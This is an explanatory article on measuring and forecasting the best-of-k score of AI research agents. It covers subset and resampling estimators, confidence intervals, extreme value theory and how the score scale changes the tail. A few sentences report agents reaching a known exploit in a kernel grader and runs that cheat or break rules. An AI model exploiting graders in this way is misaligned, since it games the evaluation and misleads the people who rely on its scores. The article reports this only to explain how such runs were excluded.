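# Forecasting how the best result of AI research agents improves with more parallel attempts

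## What a best-of-k score measures

An AI research agent is a language model with tools for writing code and running experiments. It reads the results and decides what to try next, often working for hours without human help. Agents with the same model, instructions and time limit still produce results of different quality, so anyone with enough computing power can run many agents on one problem and keep only the best result. The best-of-k score is the expected quality of the best result from k agents. Evaluators measure it from a limited number of runs and often want to forecast it for far more runs than they can pay for.

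### Tasks, attempts and scores

The tasks are open-ended. Agents try to improve a score, and there is usually no point at which the work is complete. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 separate agents on each of 12 such tasks. In one task, the agent writes a GPU kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics processor, to compute one layer of a neural network. The score is the number of times per millisecond that the kernel completes the calculation. The agent has twelve hours and can repeatedly submit new versions to a machine that checks and times them. In another task, the agent builds a model that sorts the nodes of a network into classes, with a score from 0 to 100 based on accuracy. Where the natural measure is an error, such as a model's loss, evaluators can flip its sign so that higher is still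 better.

Some tasks are closer to scientific research. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes five papers from leading machine-learning conferences and gives the agent each paper's data, grading script and older comparison methods, but withholds the paper's own method. The agent has to beat the older methods with an idea of its own.

An attempt, or run, is one agent working on a task from start to finish under a fixed limit of time or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). The attempt's score is the number that the task's grader gives to its best submission. An agent that ruins its work late in an attempt therefore keeps its earlier score, provided the earlier version was graded. The pool is the set of attempts that an evaluator has run on a task, and L is the number of attempts in the pool.

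A best-of-k score needs a rule for failed runs. Wang and colleagues give zero to a run with no valid submission and exclude a run that an infrastructure fault killed. Each zero lowers the mean and uses up one of the k attempts without raising the maximum. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) also distinguishes between counting attempts and counting valid results. Stopping after three attempts takes fewer runs when some fail, but it may produce no valid result, whereas continuing until there are three valid results guarantees one.

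### Why identical attempts differ

Language models choose their words partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and that these small differences then grow into different strategies.

The resulting spread can be larger than the differences evaluators want to measure. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six pairings of agent software and language model 52 times, and scored each resulting program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The average scores of the six pairings all lay within 0.0095 of each other, while the typical spread among runs of a single pairing was 0.0107.

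Some tasks produce much less spread. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up scientific code, reports 20 identical runs per model on each of four programs, and the variation in speedup ranged from almost none to very large. It was small on a program whose starting version already ran in parallel, so the agents were left to tune the code rather than restructure it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) similarly reports that, in a handful of repeated runs, gains from routine engineering recurred nearly every time, while gains that depended on an insight varied more. If that holds generally, extra attempts matter most on tasks where a new idea would improve the result.

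### The statistics in plain words

A distribution gives every score an attempt can get and how often it gets each one. We can't observe it directly, but the pool is a sample from it.

The mean is the average score, and the standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. On the node-classification task, Wang and colleagues' single agents had a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8. A quantile is a score that a given share of attempts does not exceed. Half of all attempts score at or below the 0.5 quantile, or median, and 99 in 100 score at or below the 0.99 quantile.

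Two attempts are independent when knowing the score of one does not help predict the score of the other. The probability that independent attempts all miss a target is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1 percent chance of beating the 0.99 quantile, they all miss it with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The best of the 100 therefore beats it about 63 percent of the time.

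The best-of-k score is the expected maximum of k attempts, which is the average an evaluator would get by repeatedly making k attempts and recording the highest score each time. Wang and colleagues write N for k, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the score max@k. Plotting the score against k gives the best-of-k curve. For node classification, the curve starts at the mean of 52.1 and reaches 69.1 at ten attempts, 76.8 at 50 and 81.5 at 100. For the GPU kernel, it starts at 7.27 and reaches 11.21, 11.77 and 11.83 at the same numbers of attempts. The first curve is still rising at 100 attempts, while the second has almost stopped. They differ because of the upper tail, the part of the distribution that holds the rare, highest scores, which can end at a ceiling, thin out quickly or thin out slowly.

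### Best-of-k, the mean and pass@k

Many tasks are scored only as success or failure, such as whether a proof is correct. For these, evaluators use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a single problem as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If p is 5 percent, 20 attempts give a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

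A threshold turns a numerical score into a pass or a fail. Wang and colleagues give an example pool of five runs that scored 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The five runs form ten possible pairs. The higher score is 9 in four of these pairs, 7 in three, 5 in two and 4 in one, so the average best-of-2 score is 7.1. If a score of 7 or more counts as a pass, seven of the ten pairs contain at least one pass.

| Attempts (k) | Best-of-k score | pass@k with the bar at 7 |
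|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

After four attempts pass@k has nothing left to gain, while the best-of-k score still rises. (The 1.0 is an estimate from a tiny pool. Only three of the five runs failed, so any four must include a pass, but four fresh attempts could all fail.)

For scores between 0 and 1, the best-of-k score is pass@k averaged over all possible passing thresholds. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) treats a numerical score as a family of pass-or-fail tests, one for each threshold t. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt scores above t. The mean score is the area under p(t) as t runs from 0 to 1. The best of k independent attempts scores above t with probability 1 − (1 − p(t))^k, which is pass@k at that threshold, and the best-of-k score is the area under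 this curve. At k = 1 it equals the mean.

The mean is a poor guide to the best-of-k score when k is greater than 1. If one agent always scores 5 and another scores 50 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, both have a mean of 5. With ten attempts each, the first still has a best-of-k score of 5, but the second has one of about 32.6. Real agents can come close to the second case. On a ResearchGym task about explaining the predictions of time-series models, Garikaparthi and colleagues' agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 0.329 over three runs, below the 0.448 of the best older method. Its best run scored 0.589 and beat the published method's 0.463. On a task about learning new classes without forgetting old ones, its average accuracy was 30.75 and its best of three was 80.42. However, a best of three from only three runs is a single observation of a maximum, and another three runs could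 easily have given a very different one.

The right number to report depends on the decision. Someone who will run an agent once and use whatever comes out should look at the mean and the spread. Someone who needs a result above a known standard should use pass@k with that standard as the threshold. The best-of-k score suits cases where every improvement is worth having and rejected attempts waste only computing time. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, defend best-case measurement as an early warning, since what an agent can do today only under favorable conditions may soon be common. They also caution that when success is improbable, one success shows that the task is feasible but is little evidence of how a typical attempt will go.

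The questions also need different amounts of data. In the flight-delay study, the best rule-abiding program from three attempts was reliably better than the program from a single attempt. Finding out which of two agents was better on average would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

### Estimating the curve and forecasting it

When k is at most L, the number of runs in the pool, an evaluator can estimate the best-of-k score from the pool. With a hundred runs and k = 10, the estimate is the average of the best scores from all the different groups of ten. When k exceeds L, the pool contains no group of that size, so the evaluator has to forecast the score using an assumption about unobserved scores. Kazdan and colleagues describe the same limit for pass@k, whose standard estimator is undefined when k exceeds the number of attempts per problem.

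Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's attempts finds an idea that scores ten times the usual result. A pool of 100 runs would miss it about 90 percent of the time, while 5,000 runs would find it more than 99 percent of the time. This agent and one without the rare ability would therefore usually produce similar pools of 100 runs, even though their best-of-5,000 scores would differ about tenfold.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general result of this kind for tasks graded pass or fail. If an evaluator makes n attempts on each task and pools the success counts, the counts determine pass@k up to k = n and in general no further, even with an unlimited supply of tasks. Using public records of 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and programming, they then calculate how precisely 16 attempts per problem would determine the share of problems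 still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. In the mildest of four cases, the highest share compatible with the counts is 1.5 times the lowest, and in the worst it is more than 2,600 times. They recommend reporting direct estimates and model-based forecasts separately, so that readers can see which numbers rest on an assumption.

Evaluators forecast anyway because the people they worry about may have far larger budgets than they do. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran their main agent three times per task. Wang and colleagues' pools of about 100 attempts came from a study that took about 95,000 agent-hours. A single run can also be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents wrote a compiler for about $20,000. A large laboratory can run many more agents. In September 2026, OpenAI put on the order of 10,000 to work at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, though these agents could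 communicate with one another. Kazdan and colleagues also point out that when hundreds of millions of people use a model, a failure that occurs once in many thousands of attempts will happen to somebody.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that an agent's ability is a curve over the computing power it may use, and that a score is only a lower bound if the curve is still rising at that point. The institute counts both longer runs and parallel runs toward that computing power. It lists estimating performance at high compute from runs that use less as an open problem, and it is developing methods to do this.

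### The four assumptions of the simplest forecast

The simplest forecast is the expected maximum of k draws from a distribution fitted to the pool. It requires a good fit and four further assumptions.

1. Attempts are independent. No agent sees another's work and no attempt builds on an earlier one. In *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark built on real paid jobs, later attempts use feedback on earlier submissions, so its researchers do not present their curve as ordinary pass@k. Agents that read each other's findings form a team, and the whole team counts as one attempt. Similar ideas do not by themselves break independence. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on one task and found the same basic recipe in all of them, which may only mean that the distribution is narrow.

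2. All attempts come from one fixed distribution, with the same model, instructions, tools and limits. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names, but they note that the company hosting a model can change what runs behind the name at any time. In one two-day batch the first and second halves had the same average to four decimals. That is reassuring for two days and gives no guarantee about a forecast that somebody uses months later.

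3. The truly best attempt is always recognized. This is perfect selection, and whatever does the picking, be it a test, a grading model or a person, is the selector. A stopwatch and a correctness check come close to perfect for a GPU kernel. They come close for flight delays too, where choosing by the scores visible to the agents cost at most 0.00005 on average compared with choosing by the hidden test. With a weaker selector, the result that somebody actually keeps is on average worse than the best-of-k score.

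4. Extra attempts cost only their own running. A kernel attempt in Wang and colleagues' study occupied one H100 processor for twelve hours of timing tests, plus a share of the processors that served the language model. A thousand attempts would need a thousand times as much, and they could run in batches. The assumption leaves out the work that begins when the runs end. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran two checks for rule-breaking on every delivered program and read every case that the checks flagged, and that reading grows with k as well.

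## Estimating the curve from the runs already made

For any k up to L, estimating the best-of-k score from the pool takes four steps.

1. Fix the limit of time or tokens before the first run, and keep it the same for every run.
2. Count each run that the agent itself ruined as an attempt with the worst score.
3. Sort the L scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the highest score in every possible subset of k runs, and average these maxima.

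### Deciding what goes into the pool

One set of runs can give curves for several time limits if the grader records scores along the way. Wang and colleagues analyzed their twelve-hour runs on node classification a second time, using the scores at hour six. They caution that an agent told it had only six hours might have paced itself differently.

Leaving out crashed runs can greatly change the curve. On a ResearchGym task about splitting materials-science text into tokens, only one of Garikaparthi and colleagues' three runs completed the main measurement. Their mean of 14.08 and best of 42.25, on a scale from 0 to 100, are consistent with one run scoring 42.25 and two scoring zero. With the zeros included, the best-of-k score is 14.1 for one attempt, 28.2 for two and 42.25 for three. Without them, only one run remains, and the estimate for a single attempt rises to 42.25, three times the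 average of all three runs.

Zero is the right score for a failed run only if zero is the worst possible result. If the score is a negated error, zero is a perfect score. In that case, a failed run can get the score of the starting program, which the user would still have.

The estimate also needs a rule for runs that cheat. On two kernel tasks, Wang and colleagues excluded runs that had reached a known exploit in the grader. Their curve for those tasks counts only honest attempts, so if a fifth of runs cheat, getting ten attempts on the curve means starting 12 or 13 runs.

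### Averaging over every subset

Nobody has to list the subsets. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m things from n. The pool has C(L, k) subsets of k runs. The i-th lowest score is the maximum of a subset if the subset contains it and draws its other k − 1 members from the i − 1 runs below it. This happens in C(i−1, k−1) subsets. The i-th lowest score therefore gets the weight

C(i−1, k−1) / C(L, k),

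and the estimate is the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights.

For the earlier example pool of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the weights at k = 2 are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the estimate is 0.4 + 1.0 + 2.1 + 3.6 = 7.1, as before. At k = 1 every run has a weight of one fifth, so the estimate is the mean, 5.4. At k = 5 the run that scored 9 has all the weight.

With a hundred runs the binomial coefficients become enormous, but the weights can be computed without them, starting from the highest score, which has weight k/L. The weight of the next score down from the i-th lowest is the i-th lowest score's weight times (i − k)/(i − 1). In the example this gives 0.4, then 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3, and so on.

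This subset estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many pools. Any k different runs from the pool are k independent attempts, so the expected maximum of each subset is exactly the best-of-k score. Averaging the maximums does not change this expected value, even though the subsets overlap heavily.

The usual formula for pass@k is the same estimator applied to scores of 0 or 1. If c of the L runs succeeded, C(L−c, k) of the C(L, k) subsets contain only failures and have a maximum of 0. The other subsets have a maximum of 1, so the average maximum is 1 − C(L−c, k)/C(L, k). For the example pool with the bar at 7, this gives the same pass@2 as before, 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. *UpBench* credits the pass@k formulation to Chen and colleagues, whose *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* appeared in 2021.

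### Why resampling with replacement comes out low

One shortcut is to draw k scores at random from the pool with replacement, and average the maximum over thousands of repetitions. The expected maximum can also be computed exactly as a weighted sum of the scores, where the i-th lowest of the L scores has weight (i^k − (i−1)^k)/L^k.

| Score | Subsets, k = 2 | With replacement, k = 2 | Subsets, k = 5 | With replacement, k = 5 |
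|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.672 |
| **Estimate** | **7.1** | **6.76** | **9** | **8.18** |

The estimates are lower because the same run can be drawn twice, and the repeat adds no new result. At k = 2 there are 25 equally likely ordered draws. Five pair a run with itself, and their maxima average 5.4, the mean of the five runs. The maxima of the other twenty average 7.1, so the estimate is 0.2 × 5.4 + 0.8 × 7.1 = 6.76. At k = 5, about a third of draws miss the best score, 9.

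The same bias appears when an evaluator puts the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k. Two passes in five runs would give a pass@2 of 0.64 instead of 0.7.

Whether runs are sampled with or without replacement hardly matters when the pool is large and k is small. With 100 runs and k = 10, the best run gets 9.6 percent of the weight with replacement and 10 percent without. At k = 100, it gets 63 percent with replacement and all of the weight without.

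### The dispute over bias and variance

Machine-learning researchers debated these two estimators for hyperparameter search before anyone ran pools of research agents. In hyperparameter search, a researcher trains a model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keeps the best version. If the researcher picks the settings at random, each training run is an independent attempt. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already defined the expected best result of n such runs.

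In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed that researchers publish the whole curve, which they estimated by sampling with replacement from the completed runs. They trained two kinds of text classifier 50 times each. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had the higher expected best score for budgets of up to about ten runs, and a neural network did better with larger budgets. Reporting only which method won after 50 runs would have hidden this. Dodge and colleagues made no claim about budgets larger than the number of runs they had made.

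Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate with replacement is biased downward, and offered the subset estimator instead. The proof compares the chance, with and without replacement, that all k draws land among the j lowest of the L scores. With replacement, this chance is (j/L)^k. Without replacement, each low score drawn leaves fewer behind, so the chance is smaller and the high scores get more weight.

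They also showed that the bias can reverse a comparison. They fitted smooth distributions to the results of real training runs, treated these as the true distributions, and drew artificial pools from them. With pools of 25 runs and k between 20 and 25, the average estimate with replacement put the worse of two document classifiers ahead.

The original team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They accepted the bias but argued that an estimator should also vary little from pool to pool. Mean squared error, a standard measure, combines the two by adding the variance to the squared bias. In simulated pools of 30 runs, the subset estimator had the highest variance, and the estimator with replacement had the lowest mean squared error. They then drew small pools from 100 real training runs of each of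 two models, and the subset estimator picked the wrong model most often.

That last test counts less against the subset estimator than it seems to. Dodge and colleagues used pools of 15 to 30 runs and compared the models only at k = L, where the subset estimator is weakest and is just the best score in the pool. With all 100 runs, they found that the estimators gave very similar curves.

Bias also does more harm in typical comparisons of agents, because it depends on the pool size, which often differs between agents. Wang and colleagues had about 100 single-agent runs per task but only ten or eleven team runs. At k = 10, drawing with replacement from ten team runs would give the best run 65 percent of the weight, instead of the 100 percent it gets without replacement, while barely changing the curve for single agents. When an evaluator averages over many tasks, random errors partly cancel,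 but a downward bias on every task remains.

The subset estimator is therefore the better default. Someone with one small pool who must report a result for a k close to L could reasonably prefer the estimate with replacement, which may well be closer to the true value. Making more runs or reporting a smaller k would be better.

### The fragile end of the curve

The subset estimator gives the best run in a pool of L runs a weight of k/L. In a pool of 100, that weight is 10% at k = 10, 50% at k = 50 and 100% at k = 100. The last point on the curve is therefore a single observation of the maximum, even if the curve leading up to it is smooth.

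The number of subsets overstates how much evidence supports a point on the curve. A pool of 100 runs has about 10^29 subsets of 50, but it can be split into only two that have no runs in common. A better guide is L/k, the number of separate groups of k runs in a pool of L.

Wang and colleagues had this problem with ten runs by teams of two agents on node classification. At 120 agent-hours, which used all ten team runs, teams scored 75.5 and separate agents 71.4 on the measured curve. With normal distributions fitted to the same scores, teams scored 69.8 and separate agents 71.6. The separate agents' figure barely changed because it came from 20 attempts out of a pool of 101, whereas the teams' measured figure was the best of all ten runs. Wang and colleagues call the teams' lead at large budgets the least certain part of the comparison.

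### Putting an interval on the estimate

Evaluators usually measure the uncertainty in the estimate with the bootstrap. They draw L runs from the pool with replacement, compute the estimate from those runs, and repeat this thousands of times. They then report the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

This works badly for maxima. Tang and colleagues tried it on pools of 50 runs drawn from known distributions. By k = 20, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 70 percent of the time. They tested the estimator with replacement, but switching to subsets does not solve the problem, because no artificial pool can contain a score above the real pool's best. Artificial pools also contain duplicates, which bring back the downward bias. For the five example runs at k = 5, the subset estimates from artificial pools would average 8.18, and none could exceed 9.

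Separate groups give a more realistic interval. The evaluator can split 100 runs at random into ten groups of ten and take the best score in each. These ten maxima are independent, so the standard error of their average is their standard deviation divided by √10. The subset estimator is at least as precise as this average, so the evaluator can put the same margin around it. On node classification, single agents' scores are close to normal with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of ten then has a standard deviation of about 6.9, so the average of the ten maxima has a standard error of about 2.2. This gives an interval of roughly 64 to 74 around the estimate of 69.1. At k = 50 there are only two groups, too few for a useful interval, and for any larger k there is only one.

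Another method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it gives a confidence interval for the median best-of-k result instead of the mean. All k attempts fall below this median with probability one half, so a pool of L runs falls entirely below it with probability 0.5^(L/k). For 100 runs and k = 10, this is about one in a thousand. By the same reasoning, the median best-of-10 result lies between the 13th-highest and second-highest scores in the pool with about 98 percent confidence.

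For 50 runs and k = 20, the probability is 18 percent, which is probably much of the reason the bootstrap failed in Tang and colleagues' test. For the best run to serve as an upper limit with 97.5 percent confidence, the number of runs, L, must be at least 5.3 times k. A pool of 100 runs is large enough for k up to about 18. For larger k, an upper limit requires an assumption about the tail, even while k is still well below L.

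### What best-of-3 figures can show

Many evaluations of research agents stop at three runs per task. ResearchGym (Garikaparthi et al.) reports each score as a share of the published method's score. Its agent averaged 0.39 over five tasks, or 0.76 when counting only the best of three runs on each task.

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, ran six research agents three times on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, all with the same language model. They measured improvement over a starting method, on most tasks as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible scores. Taking the best of three runs instead of their mean raised the average improvement from 0.193 to 0.245 for The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of experiments, and from 0.192 to 0.239 for Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it raises the score. On a task about learning handwritten digits in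 stages, Autoresearch had the higher mean (0.375 against 0.349), but The AI Scientist v2 had the higher best of three (0.727 against 0.641).

These figures show how much two extra attempts improve the best result, and averaging over 18 tasks makes them steadier. Three runs are too few to find a ceiling, although Zou and colleagues say that the best-of-3 view answers a "capacity / ceiling question". If a result turns up in one attempt out of five, all three runs will miss it about half of the time.

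Garikaparthi and colleagues put a bootstrap interval around their best-of-3 average. If they resampled runs, the interval could not extend above the scores already observed. If they resampled tasks, it would measure how much the average depends on the choice of tasks, which is a different uncertainty from the variation between runs.

Repeating the three-run experiment many times would remove the noise but would not determine the curve beyond three attempts. Suppose one agent scores 1 or 7 with equal probability. Another scores 0 a quarter of the time, 4 half of the time and 8 a quarter of the time. Both have a best-of-1 score of 4, a best-of-2 score of 5.5 and a best-of-3 score of 6.25. But the first agent's best-of-20 score is 7.0, the highest it can reach, while the second's is almost 8.

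## How fast the best score grows with k

A forecast requires an assumption about the upper tail of the score distribution. For most familiar distributions, the highest of many independent scores follows one of three patterns, depending on the tail, and each pattern has its own growth law.

### The extreme value theorem

Let F(x) be the chance that a single attempt scores x or less. The highest score in a group of k attempts, M, is at most x exactly when all k attempts score x or less, which has probability F(x)^k. As k grows, M tends to increase and its spread may change. Subtracting a suitable number b_k from M and dividing the result by a suitable positive number a_k can cancel both effects, leaving only the shape of M's distribution.

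The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes this shape. Suppose that the attempts are independent and come from one distribution, and that for some choice of a_k and b_k the distribution of (M − b_k)/a_k approaches a limit that is not a single point. Then, apart from a shift and a change of units, the limit is

G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), wherever 1 + ξx > 0.

The number ξ is the tail index. If ξ is negative, scores have a ceiling and the limit is a Weibull distribution. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)) and the limit is a Gumbel distribution, as it is for normal and exponential scores. If ξ is positive, the limit is a Fréchet distribution, as it is for Pareto scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies the same three limits to language models that answer a question many times.

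Only three limiting shapes are possible because the best of 1,000 attempts is also the best of ten group winners, each from a group of 100. Taking the best of several draws from a limiting distribution must therefore give the same shape, up to a shift and a change of scale, and only these three have that property.

The theorem resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages approach a normal distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that rescaled maxima have a limit. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, mention a distribution whose chance of exceeding x falls only as 1/ln x, too slowly for any a_k and b_k to work. For research agents, a maximum possible score is a more likely obstacle. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks, writing an exploit for a web browser, is scored by milestones from 0 to 16. If an attempt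 has any chance of reaching 16, the best of enough attempts will almost certainly be 16, and the limit is a single point. Near the top score, such a task is effectively pass-or-fail, so pass@k describes it better.

### A growth law for each tail

Let u_k be the score that a single attempt exceeds with probability 1/k, so that k(1 − F(u_k)) = 1. The best of k attempts is below u_k with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, or about 37 percent for large k, and otherwise it is usually not far above u_k. The growth laws can therefore be derived from how u_k rises with k.

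If scores have a ceiling, the chance that an attempt scores within a small distance d of it is typically about A·d^α, where A and α are constants. The best of k attempts typically falls where this chance is about 1/k, so its gap to the ceiling is about (Ak)^(−1/α). The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to k^ξ, because ξ = −1/α. Ten times as many attempts leave a tenth of the gap if scores are spread evenly up to the ceiling (α = 1), but 56 percent of it if scores are rare near the ceiling, with α = 4.

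The gap can also close faster than that. In the mathematical model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a system makes k random predictions and an ideal grader keeps the one nearest the target. The smallest distance to the target falls as 1/k, so the squared error falls as 1/k². In the paper's test on grade-school math problems, a nearly ideal grading model chose among language models' answers, and the error again fell roughly as a power of k, but with a different exponent.

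For an exponential tail, the chance that an attempt scores above x is e^(−x/s), where s is a scale in score units. Setting this chance equal to 1/k gives u_k = s ln k, so every doubling of k adds about 0.69s. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives the corresponding limit for the best score M, in which M/s − ln k approaches a Gumbel distribution. The expected best score is s(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), which is about s(ln k + 0.58) for large k.

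Normal scores thin out faster. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, the chance of exceeding a high score u is about e^(−u²/2)/(u√(2π)). Setting this equal to 1/k and taking logarithms gives

u²/2 + ln u + ½ ln(2π) = ln k.

For very large k the first term on the left dominates, so u is about √(2 ln k). With a standard deviation of σ, the gain over the mean is then about σ√(2 ln k). This formula is convenient but overestimates the gain. Wang and colleagues show that it gives 2.15 standard deviations at ten attempts, when the exact value is 1.54, and 3.03 at 100, when the exact value is 2.51. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a much closer approximation. Its formula for the expected maximum, in standard deviations, is (0.2069 ln ln k + 0.942)^4, for k from 2 to 100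 million. Solving it for k shows that the number of attempts needed rises quickly, from about 27 for a gain of two standard deviations to about 450 for three and about 18,000 for four.

With a heavy tail, the chance of exceeding x is (m/x)^α, where m is the lowest possible score. Setting this chance equal to 1/k gives u_k = m·k^(1/α). Since ξ = 1/α, the best score grows as k^ξ, so at ξ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of attempts doubles the best score. If ξ is 1 or more, the expected score is infinite even for a single attempt, and only medians and other quantiles are meaningful.

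One formula covers all of these tails approximately. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, use it to extend a distribution beyond the data. Written for attempts, with j as a smaller number of attempts and s as the scale of the tail above u_j, it is

u_k ≈ u_j + s·((k/j)^ξ − 1)/ξ,

which becomes u_j + s ln(k/j) at ξ = 0. Each tenfold increase in k therefore adds 10^ξ times as much as the one before. That is a tenth as much at ξ = −1, the same amount at ξ = 0, and about 3.2 times as much at ξ = 0.5. Small errors in ξ matter a great deal here, and they are hard to avoid: by a standard formula in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), 20 scores in the tail leave a standard error of about 0.22 when ξ is near zero.

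### Four distributions that agree at ten attempts

Suppose four agents have the same mean score, and each agent's best of ten attempts is expected to beat that mean by 1 point. Their scores follow uniform, normal, exponential and Pareto distributions, respectively.

| Distribution | ξ | Gain at k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1 | 0.41 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
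| Normal | 0 | 0.37 | 1 | 1.63 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.26 | 1 | 2.17 | 3.36 | 4.56 |
| Pareto | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1 | 4.28 | 14.7 | 47.7 |

For a uniform distribution of width w, the expected maximum is w(k/(k+1) − 1/2) above the mean. At k = 10 this is 0.409w, so a gain of 1 requires a width of 2.44, which puts the ceiling only 1.22 above the mean. For the normal distribution, the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean at k = 10 and 3.24 at k = 1,000, a ratio of 2.11. The exponential distribution's gains are 1.93s and 6.49s, a ratio of 3.36. The Pareto distribution has a mean of 2m and an expected maximum of 5.68m at k = 10 and 56.1m at k = 1,000, so its gain grows from 3.68m to 54.1m, a ratio of 14.7.

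An evaluator who knew only the mean and the best-of-10 score could not choose between forecasts of 1.2 and 14.7. The gains at k = 2 differ only because these are pure textbook distributions. A real distribution can have the middle of one and the tail of another, so its gain at k = 2 may not show which forecast is right.

In the Pareto row, the expected gain at k = 1,000 is 14.7, but the median gain is 9.8. A few enormous results pull up the average, so most people who make 1,000 attempts will get less than the expected best-of-k score. With normal scores, the median and the mean are close together. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the formula for the median of the best of k Pareto attempts, m(1 − 2^(−1/k))^(−ξ).

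### Changing the scale changes the tail

Wang and colleagues score GPU kernels by calls per millisecond, the inverse of latency (the time one call takes). If they had used negative latency instead, the same kernel would score highest, but the spacing between scores would change, and so would the upper tail of the distribution.

Suppose a kernel's latency falls below t milliseconds with probability t², for t between 0 and 1. The table gives the expected value for the best of k kernels on three scales.

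| Attempts (k) | Latency (ms) | −ln(latency) | Calls per ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 1.46 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.088 | 2.59 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 3.74 | 56.1 |

Negated latency has a ceiling at zero and a tail index of −0.5. The logarithm of latency has an exponential tail, with an index of 0. Calls per millisecond follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.5. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts saves only 0.06 milliseconds but triples the calls per millisecond. A plot of the first column would therefore show saturation, while a plot of the last column, from the same runs, would show accelerating gains. A model's loss behaves the same way if it can get arbitrarily close to zero.

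Real hardware has a minimum latency. Once attempts get close to it, all three scales have a ceiling, and the index is negative on each. Far from that minimum, a curve can follow the table over a wide range of k.

Wadsworth and colleagues prove that raising positive scores to a power or taking their logarithm can change the limiting type only if the tail is heavy. In a finite sample, though, either change shifts the apparent index for every kind of tail. They analyzed wave heights in the North Sea, where engineers also care about the square of the height because the force on a platform grows with it. The estimated index was −0.12 for height, which implies a maximum, but 0.11 for squared height, which implies no maximum. The forecast for the height that waves exceed once in a hundred years was 14.66 meters using heights and 16.27 meters using squared heights, after conversion back to heights.

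Evaluators should report scores on a scale that reflects the benefit to the user. A company that makes a fixed number of kernel calls pays for processor time, so latency suits it best. A laboratory that always keeps its processors busy and wants to run as many experiments as possible should count calls per millisecond. A logarithmic scale suits cases where a 10 percent improvement is worth the same at any level. Evaluators should choose the scale before the runs, since they could otherwise pick whichever one gives the most impressive curve.

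An apparent ceiling is especially suspect when the grader caps scores. Two of Wang and colleagues' tasks cut scores off at 100, while a groundwater task has no cap and strong answers score above 100. A ceiling at 100 on the capped tasks may not reflect any limit in the underlying problem. If the grader also records the raw measurement, evaluators can use it to estimate the tail.

Medians avoid part of the trouble because they convert exactly between scales. In the kernel example, the median best-of-100 latency is 0.083 milliseconds, and the median best-of-100 speed is 1/0.083, or 12.0 calls per millisecond. The expected values, 0.088 milliseconds and 17.7 calls per millisecond, are not reciprocals. Forecasts from a fitted tail can still differ between scales, as they did for the waves. Wadsworth and colleagues address this by treating the power as another unknown and estimating it along with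 the tail, so that uncertainty about the scale widens the forecast's interval.

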